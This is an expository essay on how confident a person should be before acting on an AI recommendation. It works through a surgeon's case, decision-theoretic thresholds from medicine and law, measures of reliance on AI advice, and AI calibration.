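# Stakes, stress and confidence thresholds for acting on AI recommendations

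## What it means to accept an AI recommendation when much is at stake

AI systems increasingly recommend actions to people who can carry them out. A hospital system may advise a surgeon to operate, and a police system may suggest a suspect for questioning. A person, here called the reviewer, usually decides whether to act on the recommendation, and can err by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. Decision theory offers a way to calculate how sure the reviewer should be before acting, while experimental psychology measures how well people tell good advice from bad. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that human sign-off does not remove the danger, because people trust automated systems too readily and miss problems the systems have not flagged. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a false report that an analyst had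 prepared with an AI chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

In a hypothetical case, a sixty-year-old man arrives at a hospital at night with severe abdominal pain. A diagnostic system processes his blood results and an ultrasound, then recommends emergency surgery for a perforated bowel (a hole in the bowel wall) with 90% confidence. The surgeon on duty has minutes to decide. *German surgeons' perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* gives the need for urgent surgery in acute abdominal pain as an example of the complex decisions that surgeons regularly face under adverse conditions. It also cites a machine-learning algorithm that predicted complications and deaths after surgery better than surgeons did, which gives the surgeon some reason to take the recommendation seriously.

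She can act on the recommendation and take the patient to theatre, check it by ordering a CT scan or calling a colleague, or set it aside and keep the patient under observation. Checking carries a loss c, which here is mostly delay. The benefit B is what he gains from the operation, compared with no operation, if his bowel is perforated, and that may be his life. The harm H is what he suffers from the operation if his bowel is intact: an anaesthetic, a wound, a risk of complications, and time lost in dealing with whatever is actually wrong. Her acceptance threshold is the lowest confidence at which operating is better than both checking and setting the recommendation aside.

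Confidence, written p, means the probability that the recommendation is right given all the evidence the surgeon has. The 90% on the screen is one piece of that evidence. A perforation usually makes the abdomen rigid, so if she presses on the man's abdomen and finds it soft, her p should drop below 90%. How good a starting point the 90% is depends on the system's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among patients for whom a well-calibrated system states 90%, about nine in ten need the operation. If only seven in ten need it when another system states 90%, a surgeon who starts from that number starts twenty percentage points too high.

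Abstention means declining to answer or recommend. The system could abstain when its evidence is thin, and the surgeon could abstain by saying that she does not know and handing the case to someone else. Time pressure means having less time than the task needs. Acute stress is the short-term bodily and mental response to a demanding or threatening situation. Time pressure and acute stress often occur together, but a veteran may stay calm when short of time, and a trainee may be badly stressed with an hour to spare.

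When an AI system recommends surgery for a perforated bowel, a surgeon over-relies on it if she operates and finds the bowel healthy, and under-relies on it if she sets the recommendation aside and the bowel was perforated. Both terms describe how the decision turned out, not whether she decided well. If she acts on every recommendation that a well-calibrated system makes with 90% confidence, she will over-rely about one time in ten, and she may have no way of knowing which time. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors, which nobody can spot, from systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might recognise. For example, a surgeon who knows that the system misreads patients with scars from earlier bowel surgery can catch those errors. If all the errors are random, reviewing each case adds nothing to accuracy, and the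 best policy is always to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the system. But that policy treats every error as equally bad, which is doubtful when the stakes are high.

### What "high stakes" can mean

The stakes of a decision are how much better things turn out if it is right than if it is wrong. "High stakes" covers several features that can vary separately. *Article 7* of the European Union's AI Act separates some of them in setting out what the European Commission must weigh before adding a new use to the law's list of high-risk AI systems. The provision takes effect for that list in December 2027.

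The most obvious feature of a high-stakes decision is the size of the outcome. Article 7 covers both the intensity of a harm and the number of people it could affect. In the surgeon's case, the possible harm is extreme but would affect only the patient.

The size of the stakes does not show how much worse one error is than the other. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) gave the classic example of imbalance. He held that we need far more assurance that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The drug case has high stakes, but its errors are also unequal, because clearing a poisonous batch kills people, whereas holding back a safe one mostly costs money (unless patients are waiting for it). In the surgeon's case both errors are grave, since an untreated perforation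 can kill and so can an unnecessary operation on a frail patient. Article 7 allows for this by listing the size and likelihood of a system's benefits, alongside its harms, as factors to consider.

Under Article 7, no adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. That makes sense for sorting AI systems into risk classes, but it doesn't help the surgeon, because both of her possible errors damage health. Her choices do differ in how reversible they are, since she can still operate after waiting half an hour but cannot undo an incision. A check is worth the delay largely because waiting keeps a choice open, provided that the patient does not deteriorate too far in the meantime.

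The surgeon also decides for somebody else. The factors in Article 7 include how far the people at risk depend on the outcome, whether they could reasonably opt out, and how much less power or knowledge they have than whoever uses the system. A man in severe pain at night depends heavily on the outcome, cannot reasonably opt out, and has far less power and knowledge than his surgeon. It is not obvious that harm to others should change how sure the surgeon needs to be, but it does change whose values determine B and H. A patient who dreads a long recovery more than a small added risk of death would weigh the errors differently from his surgeon, and the decision should use the patient's weights.

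Article 7's criteria don't include personal blame, which is reasonable because blame falls on the reviewer and the law is concerned with the people affected. Still, blame may be what a reviewer feels most strongly, and it can push her toward either accepting or overriding a recommendation. In a hospital whose managers expect staff to follow the system, a surgeon who overrides a correct recommendation will have to justify her decision. If she personally signs for every operation, she will regret a needless operation most. Blame can therefore change what she does even when what is best for the patient stays the same.

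### Judging, taking advice and judging again

Most of the evidence on how people handle AI advice comes from one experimental design, which is older than the AI systems being studied. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A participant, called the judge, first answers alone, then receives advice and gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used a procedure of this kind.

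If the surgeon operates and the system was right to recommend it, she may have weighed the advice and seen its merit, or she might have operated anyway. Only a first answer recorded before she saw the advice can show which. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case where the first answer and the advice agree, because an unchanged answer there doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. When there are two possible answers, the remaining cases can end in four ways.

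| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

From these outcomes Schemmer and colleagues build two measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
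- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always defers to the system scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows its recommendations scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online. Each participant classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, before and after seeing a program's verdict. The program was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict switched to the correct answer in 29.59% of cases where they had first been wrong and the program was right, and they kept their answer in 71.87% of cases where they had first been right and the program was wrong.

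Schemmer and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, and the lower one as a sign of severe under-reliance. But keeping a correct answer 71.87% of the time means abandoning it 28.13% of the time. These participants therefore switched at almost the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong, with a difference of about 1.5 percentage points on measures with standard errors of about three points each. They seem to have hardly been able to tell when to switch, though the comparison is rough because the reviews that a person first misjudged may differ from the rest. Their accuracy fell slightly after the advice, from 55.50% to 53.94%. Another group, which also saw which words had driven the program's verdict, switched to correct advice 38.87% of the time and to wrong advice 30.55% of the time, a wider gap.

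It is also unclear whether the low rate of switching was a mistake. The program did no better than chance on the reviews participants saw, so its advice was no help to anyone who couldn't tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. It would be much harder to justify a surgeon rejecting 70% of the correct recommendations from a system that is right 90% of the time. The two measures show how people respond to advice, but whether the response was sensible also depends on how often the advice is right and how serious each error would be.

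These experiments differ most from the operating theatre in the consequences of error. Participants in the hotel-review study earned 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed payment of 5.83 euros, so their judgment could earn them at most 1.92 euros. A wrong switch lost them as much as a right switch gained, and it harmed nobody else. Larger payments would raise the stakes, but losses would still equal gains and fall only on the participant. Participants are also usually laypeople, as they were in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Some studies have come closer to clinical conditions, though they used simulations in which no patient could die. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined mannequins standing in for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked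 them to prescribe fluids and drugs for the next hour. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested 38 intensive care physicians in a physical simulation.

The standard design differs from the surgeon's decision in two more ways. It normally forces a choice between keeping an answer and changing it, with no option to check further before deciding. It also leaves out cases where the person and the system make the same mistake. If the surgeon already suspects a perforation and the system wrongly confirms it, the patient undergoes a needless operation, but neither measure counts the error. Older studies use a broader definition, under which any final answer that follows wrong advice counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each definition and two using a third scheme. The broad definition is the one that matters for the patient, because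 the operation leaves the same wound whatever the surgeon thought beforehand.

### Two claims about stakes

According to a common view of high-stakes decisions, people try harder to evaluate advice when more depends on the answer, but the pressure makes them worse at it. There is at least evidence that stakes change behaviour. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money stakes affected participants' accuracy, how often they asked for AI advice and how often they admitted to not knowing.

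The two measures make this claim specific. If high stakes sharpen evaluation, people should switch to correct advice more often and also keep their own correct answers more often. If high stakes impair it, both rates should fall. When one rate rises and the other falls, people have become more deferential or more stubborn, and their ability to tell good advice from bad may not have changed at all. A surgeon who grows warier of the system under pressure will make fewer needless incisions but miss more perforations. An experiment that counted only over-reliance would record this as an improvement. This risk is real because 13 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

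People ought to have more confidence before acting when the stakes are higher, according to the normative claim that Rudner's argument supports. He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on "how serious a mistake would be". He was analysing what acceptance involves, and said that only empirical study could show what scientists actually do. Some philosophers held that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others, much as the diagnostic system reports 90% and leaves the decision to the surgeon. Rudner replied that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what that probability is. If he is right, the system's 90% already depends on somebody's decision about how much evidence was enough.

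Rudner wrote about mistakes in rejecting a hypothesis as well as in accepting one. The surgeon's case is difficult for the claim because the stakes are high whichever way she errs. If she demands more confidence before she operates, she needs less confidence to leave a patient alone, and some of the patients she leaves alone will have a perforated bowel.

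## How the costs of error set the threshold

If the surgeon can compare how bad her two possible errors would be, she can calculate how confident she must be before she operates. Suppose for now that she can't check anything, and must either operate or leave the patient under observation. If the bowel is perforated, which has probability p, operating gains B. If it is intact, which has probability 1 − p, operating loses H. Not operating counts as zero, because B and H both measure the operation against doing without it. On average, then, operating is worth

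pB − (1 − p)H

She should operate whenever this comes to more than zero, which means whenever pB > (1 − p)H. Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and dividing by B + H gives the acceptance threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a needless operation would do nine times as much harm as a necessary one would do good, so B = 10 and H = 90. The threshold is then 90/100, or 0.90. If the surgeon takes the system's 90% at face value, her confidence is exactly at the threshold, and a soft abdomen would lower it below that.

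If B is 90 and H is 10 instead, the threshold falls to 0.10, and she should operate even when she thinks the recommendation is probably wrong. If she operated on ten patients who each had a 20% chance of a perforation, she would expect eight needless operations, at a total loss of 80, and two necessary ones, at a total gain of 180. Failing to operate on a perforation is now the worse error. A real perforated bowel is probably closer to this case than to the first, since it can kill if untreated, although a very frail patient might be closer to the first.

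The rule needs only the ratio of the two numbers. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) defines the threshold odds of disease as the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the harm of failing to treat a sick one. A surgeon who is unwilling to put a number on a life can still say how many needless operations she would accept to avoid missing one perforation. If she would accept nine, her threshold odds are one to nine, a probability of 0.10.

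### The rule in medicine

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the rule to medicine in 1975, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat with no further test available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation, which starts from the four outcomes of treating or not treating a patient who is sick or healthy. B is the difference between the sick patient's two outcomes, and H is the difference between the healthy patient's two outcomes. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), or equivalently H/(H + B). *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces part of the idea to Charles Peirce, who in 1884 weighed the profit from correctly predicting a tornado against the loss from a false prediction.

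Doctors' habits broadly fit the rule. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. Both decisions have high stakes, but one threshold is low and the other is high. The threshold can also vary within a single disease. In tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. A doctor should therefore need less confidence to treat the sicker patient.

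B must allow for the chance that the action fails even when the recommendation is right. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis*, extended Pauker and Kassirer's model to treatments that sometimes fail. Suppose, for example, that B = 90 when surgery succeeds, that it succeeds half the time, and that a patient with a perforation is no better or worse off after a failed operation than with no operation. The average benefit is then 45, and with H = 10 the threshold rises from 0.10 to 10/55, or about 0.18.

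The patient's values can move the threshold further than most clinical facts do. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider people who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking rivaroxaban, which prevents clots but causes bleeding. In the trial they use, the drug prevented 81.2% of recurrences, and they put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if his risk of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients think a bleed is about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For patients at the extreme, who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, it is 0.3%, about a twentieth of the first figure, even though the evidence about the drug is the same.

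Djulbegovic and colleagues also explain that doctors seldom use the model at the bedside because its thresholds often look implausible. Careless use of the model in the clot example gives a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends. This counts the same risk twice. The 83% comes from dividing 5.9% by 7.1%, the share of untreated patients in the trial who had another clot, but that risk was already the probability in question. The surgeon would make a similar mistake if she used the average benefit of emergency surgery among all patients with severe abdominal pain as B. That average already includes patients whose bowels were intact, so multiplying it by p would discount for them again. B has to be the gain for a patient who has a perforation.

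### The rule in court

A court that convicts on uncertain evidence faces the surgeon's problem. H is the harm of convicting an innocent person, and B is what society gains by convicting a guilty one instead of letting him go. The legal scholar John Kaplan derived the same threshold for verdicts in 1968. In *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), Ligertwood works through Kaplan's formula with the ratio in William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which matches the "balance of probabilities" that courts use in most civil cases. (The ratio of ten to one describes how bad the errors are, not how often they happen. How many guilty people go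 free for each innocent person convicted also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how strong the evidence tends to be.)

American judges have reasoned in much the same way. The US Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112. The trial judge conceded that the evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but New York law required only that guilt be more likely than not. The Supreme Court ruled that a child, like an adult, could not lose his liberty on that standard. Justice Harlan agreed and, citing Kaplan, wrote that a lower standard frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should reflect "the comparative social disutility" of the two errors.

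The US Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) set an intermediate threshold for committing someone to a mental hospital against his will. The court required more than a bare balance of probabilities, because wrongful confinement could injure the person far more than a wrongful release would harm the state, but it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Doctors, relatives and friends would have continuing chances to notice and correct a wrongful commitment, which makes H smaller than for a wrongful conviction. A person with a severe mental illness also suffers if untreated, which makes B larger. Both points lower H/(H + B). The court added that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet the criminal standard in many cases. Difficulty in being sure doesn't by itself reduce how sure one ought to be, so this supports a lower threshold only because, as the court went on to argue,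 many patients in desperate need would go without care, which again makes B large.

Ligertwood objects to letting juries apply the formula case by case. He imagines a man charged with one of a series of burglaries. If the man committed them all, acquitting him would do enormous damage. If he is innocent, a jury might think a wrongful conviction would do him little harm because he is unemployed and has a bad record and no family. The formula would then allow a conviction on slight evidence. The criminal law prevents this by fixing the standard in advance and directing the jury to decide only what happened. The objection also applies outside the courts, because anyone who sets B and H separately for each case can choose numbers that justify what they already wanted to do. A hospital that agrees beforehand on a threshold for each kind of operation gives up some precision, but it protects patients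 from thresholds chosen to justify a decision already made.

### Why size cancels out

Multiplying B and H by the same factor k leaves the threshold unchanged, because k cancels in kH/(kH + kB). With B = 10 and H = 90 the threshold is 0.90, and with B = 1,000 and H = 9,000 it is still 0.90. The expected value of acting becomes a hundred times larger in magnitude, but it changes from negative to positive at the same p. Raising both stakes by the same factor therefore gives no reason to demand more confidence before acting.

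Many people find it hard to accept that higher stakes don't always call for a higher threshold, perhaps because they picture only one of the possible errors. *Session 13* (2012), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes on Kaplan, raises the question of whether the cost of freeing a guilty person rises along with the cost of convicting an innocent one. A wrongful conviction for murder is much worse than one for shoplifting, but so is a wrongful acquittal. If both costs grow in proportion, the two crimes call for the same standard of proof. *Criminal proof*, a philosophical article on whether the standard should vary by crime, rejects the case for a radically flexible standard based on consequences. It does defend a higher standard for crimes with more severe punishments, but on other grounds.

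Judges have disagreed about whether gravity should matter in civil cases. In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, a 1938 Australian divorce case that Ligertwood discusses, Justice Dixon held that a court should consider how grave the consequences of a finding would be. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the opposite view in a case about placing children in care. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) quotes Baroness Hale's statement that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor that of the consequences should make any difference. Both positions can fit the formula. A finding of adultery in 1938 stigmatized only one side, so H was larger than B. In a care case, a wrong decision either takes a child from her family or leaves her with parents who may seriously abuse her. If those two harms are about equally bad, the threshold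 stays at one half however severe they are.

### When higher stakes do raise the threshold

Higher stakes raise the threshold when harm grows faster than benefit. If B = H = 10, the threshold is 0.50. If B then doubles to 20 while H grows to 80, the threshold rises to 0.80. The surgeon would face this with an older, frailer patient, who is in more danger from the anaesthetic and perhaps has fewer years to gain. Higher stakes can just as easily lower the threshold, as in tuberculous meningitis, where sicker patients have more to gain from treatment. We therefore can't tell whether higher stakes call for more confidence without knowing which error has become worse.

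Irreversible harm can also raise the threshold if waiting keeps a choice open. Suppose that B = H = 20, so the threshold is 0.50 when the surgeon must decide immediately. Now suppose that the diagnosis will become clear if she waits half an hour, and that operating then would still bring nine-tenths of the benefit. Waiting is worth 0.9pB, because she will operate only if the bowel is perforated. Operating at once is worth pB − (1 − p)H, which is better only if 0.1pB > (1 − p)H. The threshold for operating at once is therefore H/(H + 0.1B), or 20/22, which is about 0.91. If waiting would lose half the benefit, the threshold drops to 20/30, or about 0.67.

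These thresholds don't depend on the size of the stakes either. If B = H = 200 and waiting still preserves nine-tenths of the benefit, the threshold is still 0.91. It rises above 0.50 because an incision can't be undone, whereas a surgeon who waits half an hour can still operate. Large harms are often permanent, which may be why people associate high stakes with caution. But waiting can also cause permanent harm, as when a patient dies of an untreated perforation, so the argument supports waiting only while it preserves some of the benefit of acting.

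Aversion to large losses is a third reason, and here size does matter. Economists often represent it with logarithmic utility, under which a person values money by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Take someone with wealth of 100 who can win or lose 10 on a recommendation. She should accept if

p ln(110) + (1 − p) ln(90) > ln(100)

which requires p above 0.525. If she can win or lose 50, she needs p above 0.631. The sums are balanced in both bets, and yet the larger bet requires more confidence.

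This is consistent with the cancellation, because in the larger bet the harm has grown more than the benefit when both are measured by their value to her. The effect also depends on how much of her wealth is at risk. Someone with 10,000 who can win or lose 50 needs a confidence of only about 0.501. An insurer or a large hospital trust that makes thousands of separate decisions about money therefore has little reason to be more cautious than the simple formula requires, unless one error could ruin it or many decisions could go wrong together.

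In the betting example, declining is safe because the bettor keeps her 100, but the surgeon has no safe option. Risk aversion favours inaction only where inaction is safer. If acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act would leave the patient equally badly off, and both correct decisions would leave him equally well off, the threshold is 0.50 however strongly the surgeon dislikes large losses.

The probability p that the system is right may itself be uncertain. A surgeon might think that the system's 90% could as easily be 80% or 100%. This doubt doesn't by itself raise the threshold for operating, because the value of operating is linear in p and so depends only on the average, which is still 90%. The doubt does make a check more attractive, since a check might reveal which figure is right.

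Doubt about the system's stated confidence should change the decision when that confidence is consistently too high or too low. If only seven in ten patients need the operation when the system states 90%, the surgeon should put 0.70 into the rule and keep the same threshold. Such errors matter most when the threshold is extreme. With B = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 0.99, so acting at a stated confidence of 0.995 looks worthwhile. If the true figure is 0.98, acting loses about 1 on average, as much as a correct decision gains. If B and H were equal, the threshold would be 0.5 and the same error would not change the decision. Similarly, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the standard rule for when a classifier should decline to answer is no longer optimal when its probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

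### What changes when the surgeon can check

So far the surgeon has mostly had to choose between operating and not operating. Pauker and Kassirer added testing as a third option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which creates two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and follow the result in between.

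The thresholds are easiest to derive for a perfect check, which always reveals the truth and costs c. (A real CT scan can miss a perforation, which makes it worth less.) The surgeon has three options:

- Setting the recommendation aside is worth 0.
- Acting unchecked is worth pB − (1 − p)H.
- Checking is worth pB − c, because she pays c every time and operates only when the bowel is perforated.

Checking is better than dropping the matter when pB > c, which means p > c/B. It is better than acting unchecked when (1 − p)H > c, which means p < 1 − c/H. She should therefore check when p is between c/B and 1 − c/H, drop the matter when p is below that range, and act unchecked when p is above it. Böttcher and Felder's more general thresholds allow for imperfect tests and reduce to these two when the test is perfect.

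In pattern recognition, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a machine that sorts items into classes should refuse to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the principle that the machine should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, where an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c. The machine should answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, "no" if it is below c, and refuse in between. This is the perfect-check rule with B = H = 1. The 2020 paper also notes that if c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. A reviewer likewise needs to know only which side of a threshold the probability is on, so a precise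 estimate matters only near the thresholds.

| B | H | c | Set aside below | Act unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 0.056 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Between the first two rows, B and H grow tenfold while the check still costs 1, and the range in which checking is best widens from 0.05–0.95 to 0.005–0.995. At a confidence of 0.97, the reviewer should act at once in the smaller case and check in the larger one. Higher stakes raise the confidence she needs to act unchecked and lower the confidence at which she may ignore the recommendation, so she should check when the system gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe but not when it gives a 2% chance of a nuisance.

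The third row shows that this happens only if the burden of checking, c, doesn't grow in step with B and H. When all three grow tenfold, the range returns to what it was. The price of a check often does stay the same, since a CT scan costs no more for a patient who might die than for one who might be uncomfortable. The harm from delay usually grows, because the patient with the most to gain from surgery tends to have the most to lose by waiting. In emergencies, then, larger stakes may widen the range much less than the second row suggests, or not at all.

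The last three rows use the values that earlier gave a threshold of 0.10 without a check. If a scan costs 1, the surgeon should operate unchecked only if her confidence is above 0.90. If the patient is deteriorating and the delay raises the cost to 5, she should operate unchecked above 0.50, so at 0.90 she should go straight to theatre. At a cost of 9, the range of confidence in which the scan is worthwhile shrinks to a single point, the original threshold of 0.10. A perfect check is never worth more than BH/(B + H), which is 900/100 = 9 here, and it is worth that much only when her confidence is exactly at the original threshold, where operating and not operating are equally good choices without it.

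Some evidence suggests that doctors order tests across a wider range of probabilities for graver conditions. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) gave 200 clinicians in the United States and Switzerland online descriptions of patients, with randomly varied probabilities of disease. The clinicians chose whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. American doctors tested for influenza when its probability was between 4.5% and 55%, and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) between 3.8% and 76%. Swiss doctors tested for influenza between 32% and 68%, and for acute coronary syndrome between 0.7% and 58%.

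In both countries the range was wider for the more dangerous condition, as the model predicts. But American doctors needed more confidence to treat the heart condition without testing than to treat influenza without testing, while Swiss doctors needed less. The study can't isolate the effect of stakes, because influenza and heart disease also differ in their tests and treatments, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Still, it fits the view that higher stakes are a more dependable reason to test than to demand more certainty before treating.

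### Whether advisers should set thresholds

Rudner claimed that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. If "serious" means that one error is much worse than the other, the claim follows from H/(H + B). If it means only that a great deal is at stake, the threshold for a final decision stays the same, but gathering more evidence first will often be worthwhile. Both points apply to Rudner's drug example, since its two errors are unequal and testing another sample is a small burden compared with a death.

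*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), by Richard Jeffrey, is the best-known defence of the opposing view, that scientists should report only probabilities. Jeffrey argued that one hypothesis may serve many decisions with different costs of error, so no single amount of evidence could be enough for all of them. His argument fits the surgeon's case well, because the developers of a diagnostic system cannot know whether tonight's patient is frail, or how he weighs a long recovery against a small risk of death. If their system reported only "operate" or "do not operate", it would apply one ratio of H to B to every patient.

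Rudner had already argued in 1953 that reporting a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because settling on one means accepting a hypothesis about it. This argument isn't decisive, because a scientist can hold a probability tentatively and revise it without accepting it. Heather Douglas made a stronger case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions scientists make long before they report a result. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify slides of rat liver, and experts disagreed about some of them. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks overstating the danger and regulating industry needlessly, while not counting it risks leaving people exposed. The final probability depends on such choices, and the person who receives it usually can't undo them.

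A diagnostic system depends on similar choices. Somebody decided which past patients counted as having a perforation, and what to do with doubtful scans and missing records. Douglas's argument shows that the 90% on the surgeon's screen depends partly on value judgments. That doesn't mean the developers should choose her threshold, because they still don't know her patient. Where they can, they should report the probability and disclose the doubtful choices behind it, ideally with the figure other reasonable choices would have given.

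In practice, keeping the two jobs apart also prevents the harm of a needless operation from being counted twice. Suppose B = 15 and H = 85 for one patient, so the threshold is 0.85, and no check is available. The evidence supports a confidence of 90%, but the developers worry about needless operations and have adjusted the system to report 80%. The surgeon applies her threshold to the 80% and does not operate. She has already allowed for the harm of a needless operation in her threshold, and the developers have allowed for it again in the reported confidence, so the patient misses an operation that was worthwhile by his own values.

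## Whether the AI's stated confidence can carry a threshold

The surgeon's threshold is only as useful as the estimate of p that she compares with it. Much of that estimate comes from the confidence on the screen, so an error in that confidence can affect her decision. Some systems don't report a probability. A face-matching score, for example, measures how alike two photographs are, and converting it to p requires counting how often matches with that score were right.

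### Measuring calibration

People often explain calibration by imagining a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes looser and stricter standards for her forecasts. The loosest requires only that her average forecast match the share of days on which it rains. If half the days were wet, she could meet it by forecasting 90% before every dry day and 10% before every wet one. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid set a much stricter standard, under which it must rain on about 10% of the days when she forecasts 10%, and so on for every value she uses.

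A reliability diagram shows how close a system comes to Dawid's requirement. To draw one for the diagnostic system, a hospital groups past recommendations by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each group, it plots the share that turned out right against the average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the system is overconfident.

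Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use the common version with ten groups of equal width:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in group k and N is the total. The formula averages the absolute gap between accuracy and stated confidence across the groups, weighting each group by its number of cases. A result of 0.05 means stated confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average.

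A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. If 70% of the patients on a ward need surgery and the system states 70% for each, its calibration error is zero, but it doesn't help the surgeon tell which ones need it. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time. Its calibration is perfect, while a model that stated 0% and answered everything correctly would have the worst possible calibration score. A separate measure, AUROC, captures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

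### Errors near the top of the scale

An average over all cases can hide a serious error in the few that matter most. Suppose the diagnostic system makes 1,000 recommendations. In 950 of them, its stated confidence is below 90% and exactly right. In the other 50, it states 95%, but only 40 of those patients (80%) have a perforation. The expected calibration error is 50/1,000 × 0.15 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points, and most people would call the system excellent.

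Suppose that B = 1 and H = 9, so the threshold is 0.90, and that no check is available. The surgeon acts only on the 50 recommendations at 95%. She expects each to be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, but each is actually worth an average of 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 9 = −1. Over the 50 patients, she expects a gain of 50 × 0.5 = 25 and gets a loss of 50, so her patients would have been better off if she had ignored the system.

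Rearranging the value of acting shows what such errors cost in general:

pB − (1 − p)H = (B + H) × (p − threshold)

Each percentage point by which the true p falls short of the stated one therefore reduces the expected net benefit by (B + H)/100 per acceptance. With B = 10 and H = 90, the threshold is still 0.90, but the same overconfidence now reduces the net benefit by 10 per patient instead of 1. Larger stakes make a badly calibrated system more harmful to follow, even when the threshold stays the same.

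Errors can also cancel out inside a single group. If stated confidence is 91% for half the patients in the 90% to 100% group and 99% for the other half, but the system is right about 99% of the first half and 91% of the second, then stated confidence and accuracy both average 95%. The measured gap is zero, yet a surgeon with a 95% threshold would act only on the half for which the system is less accurate.

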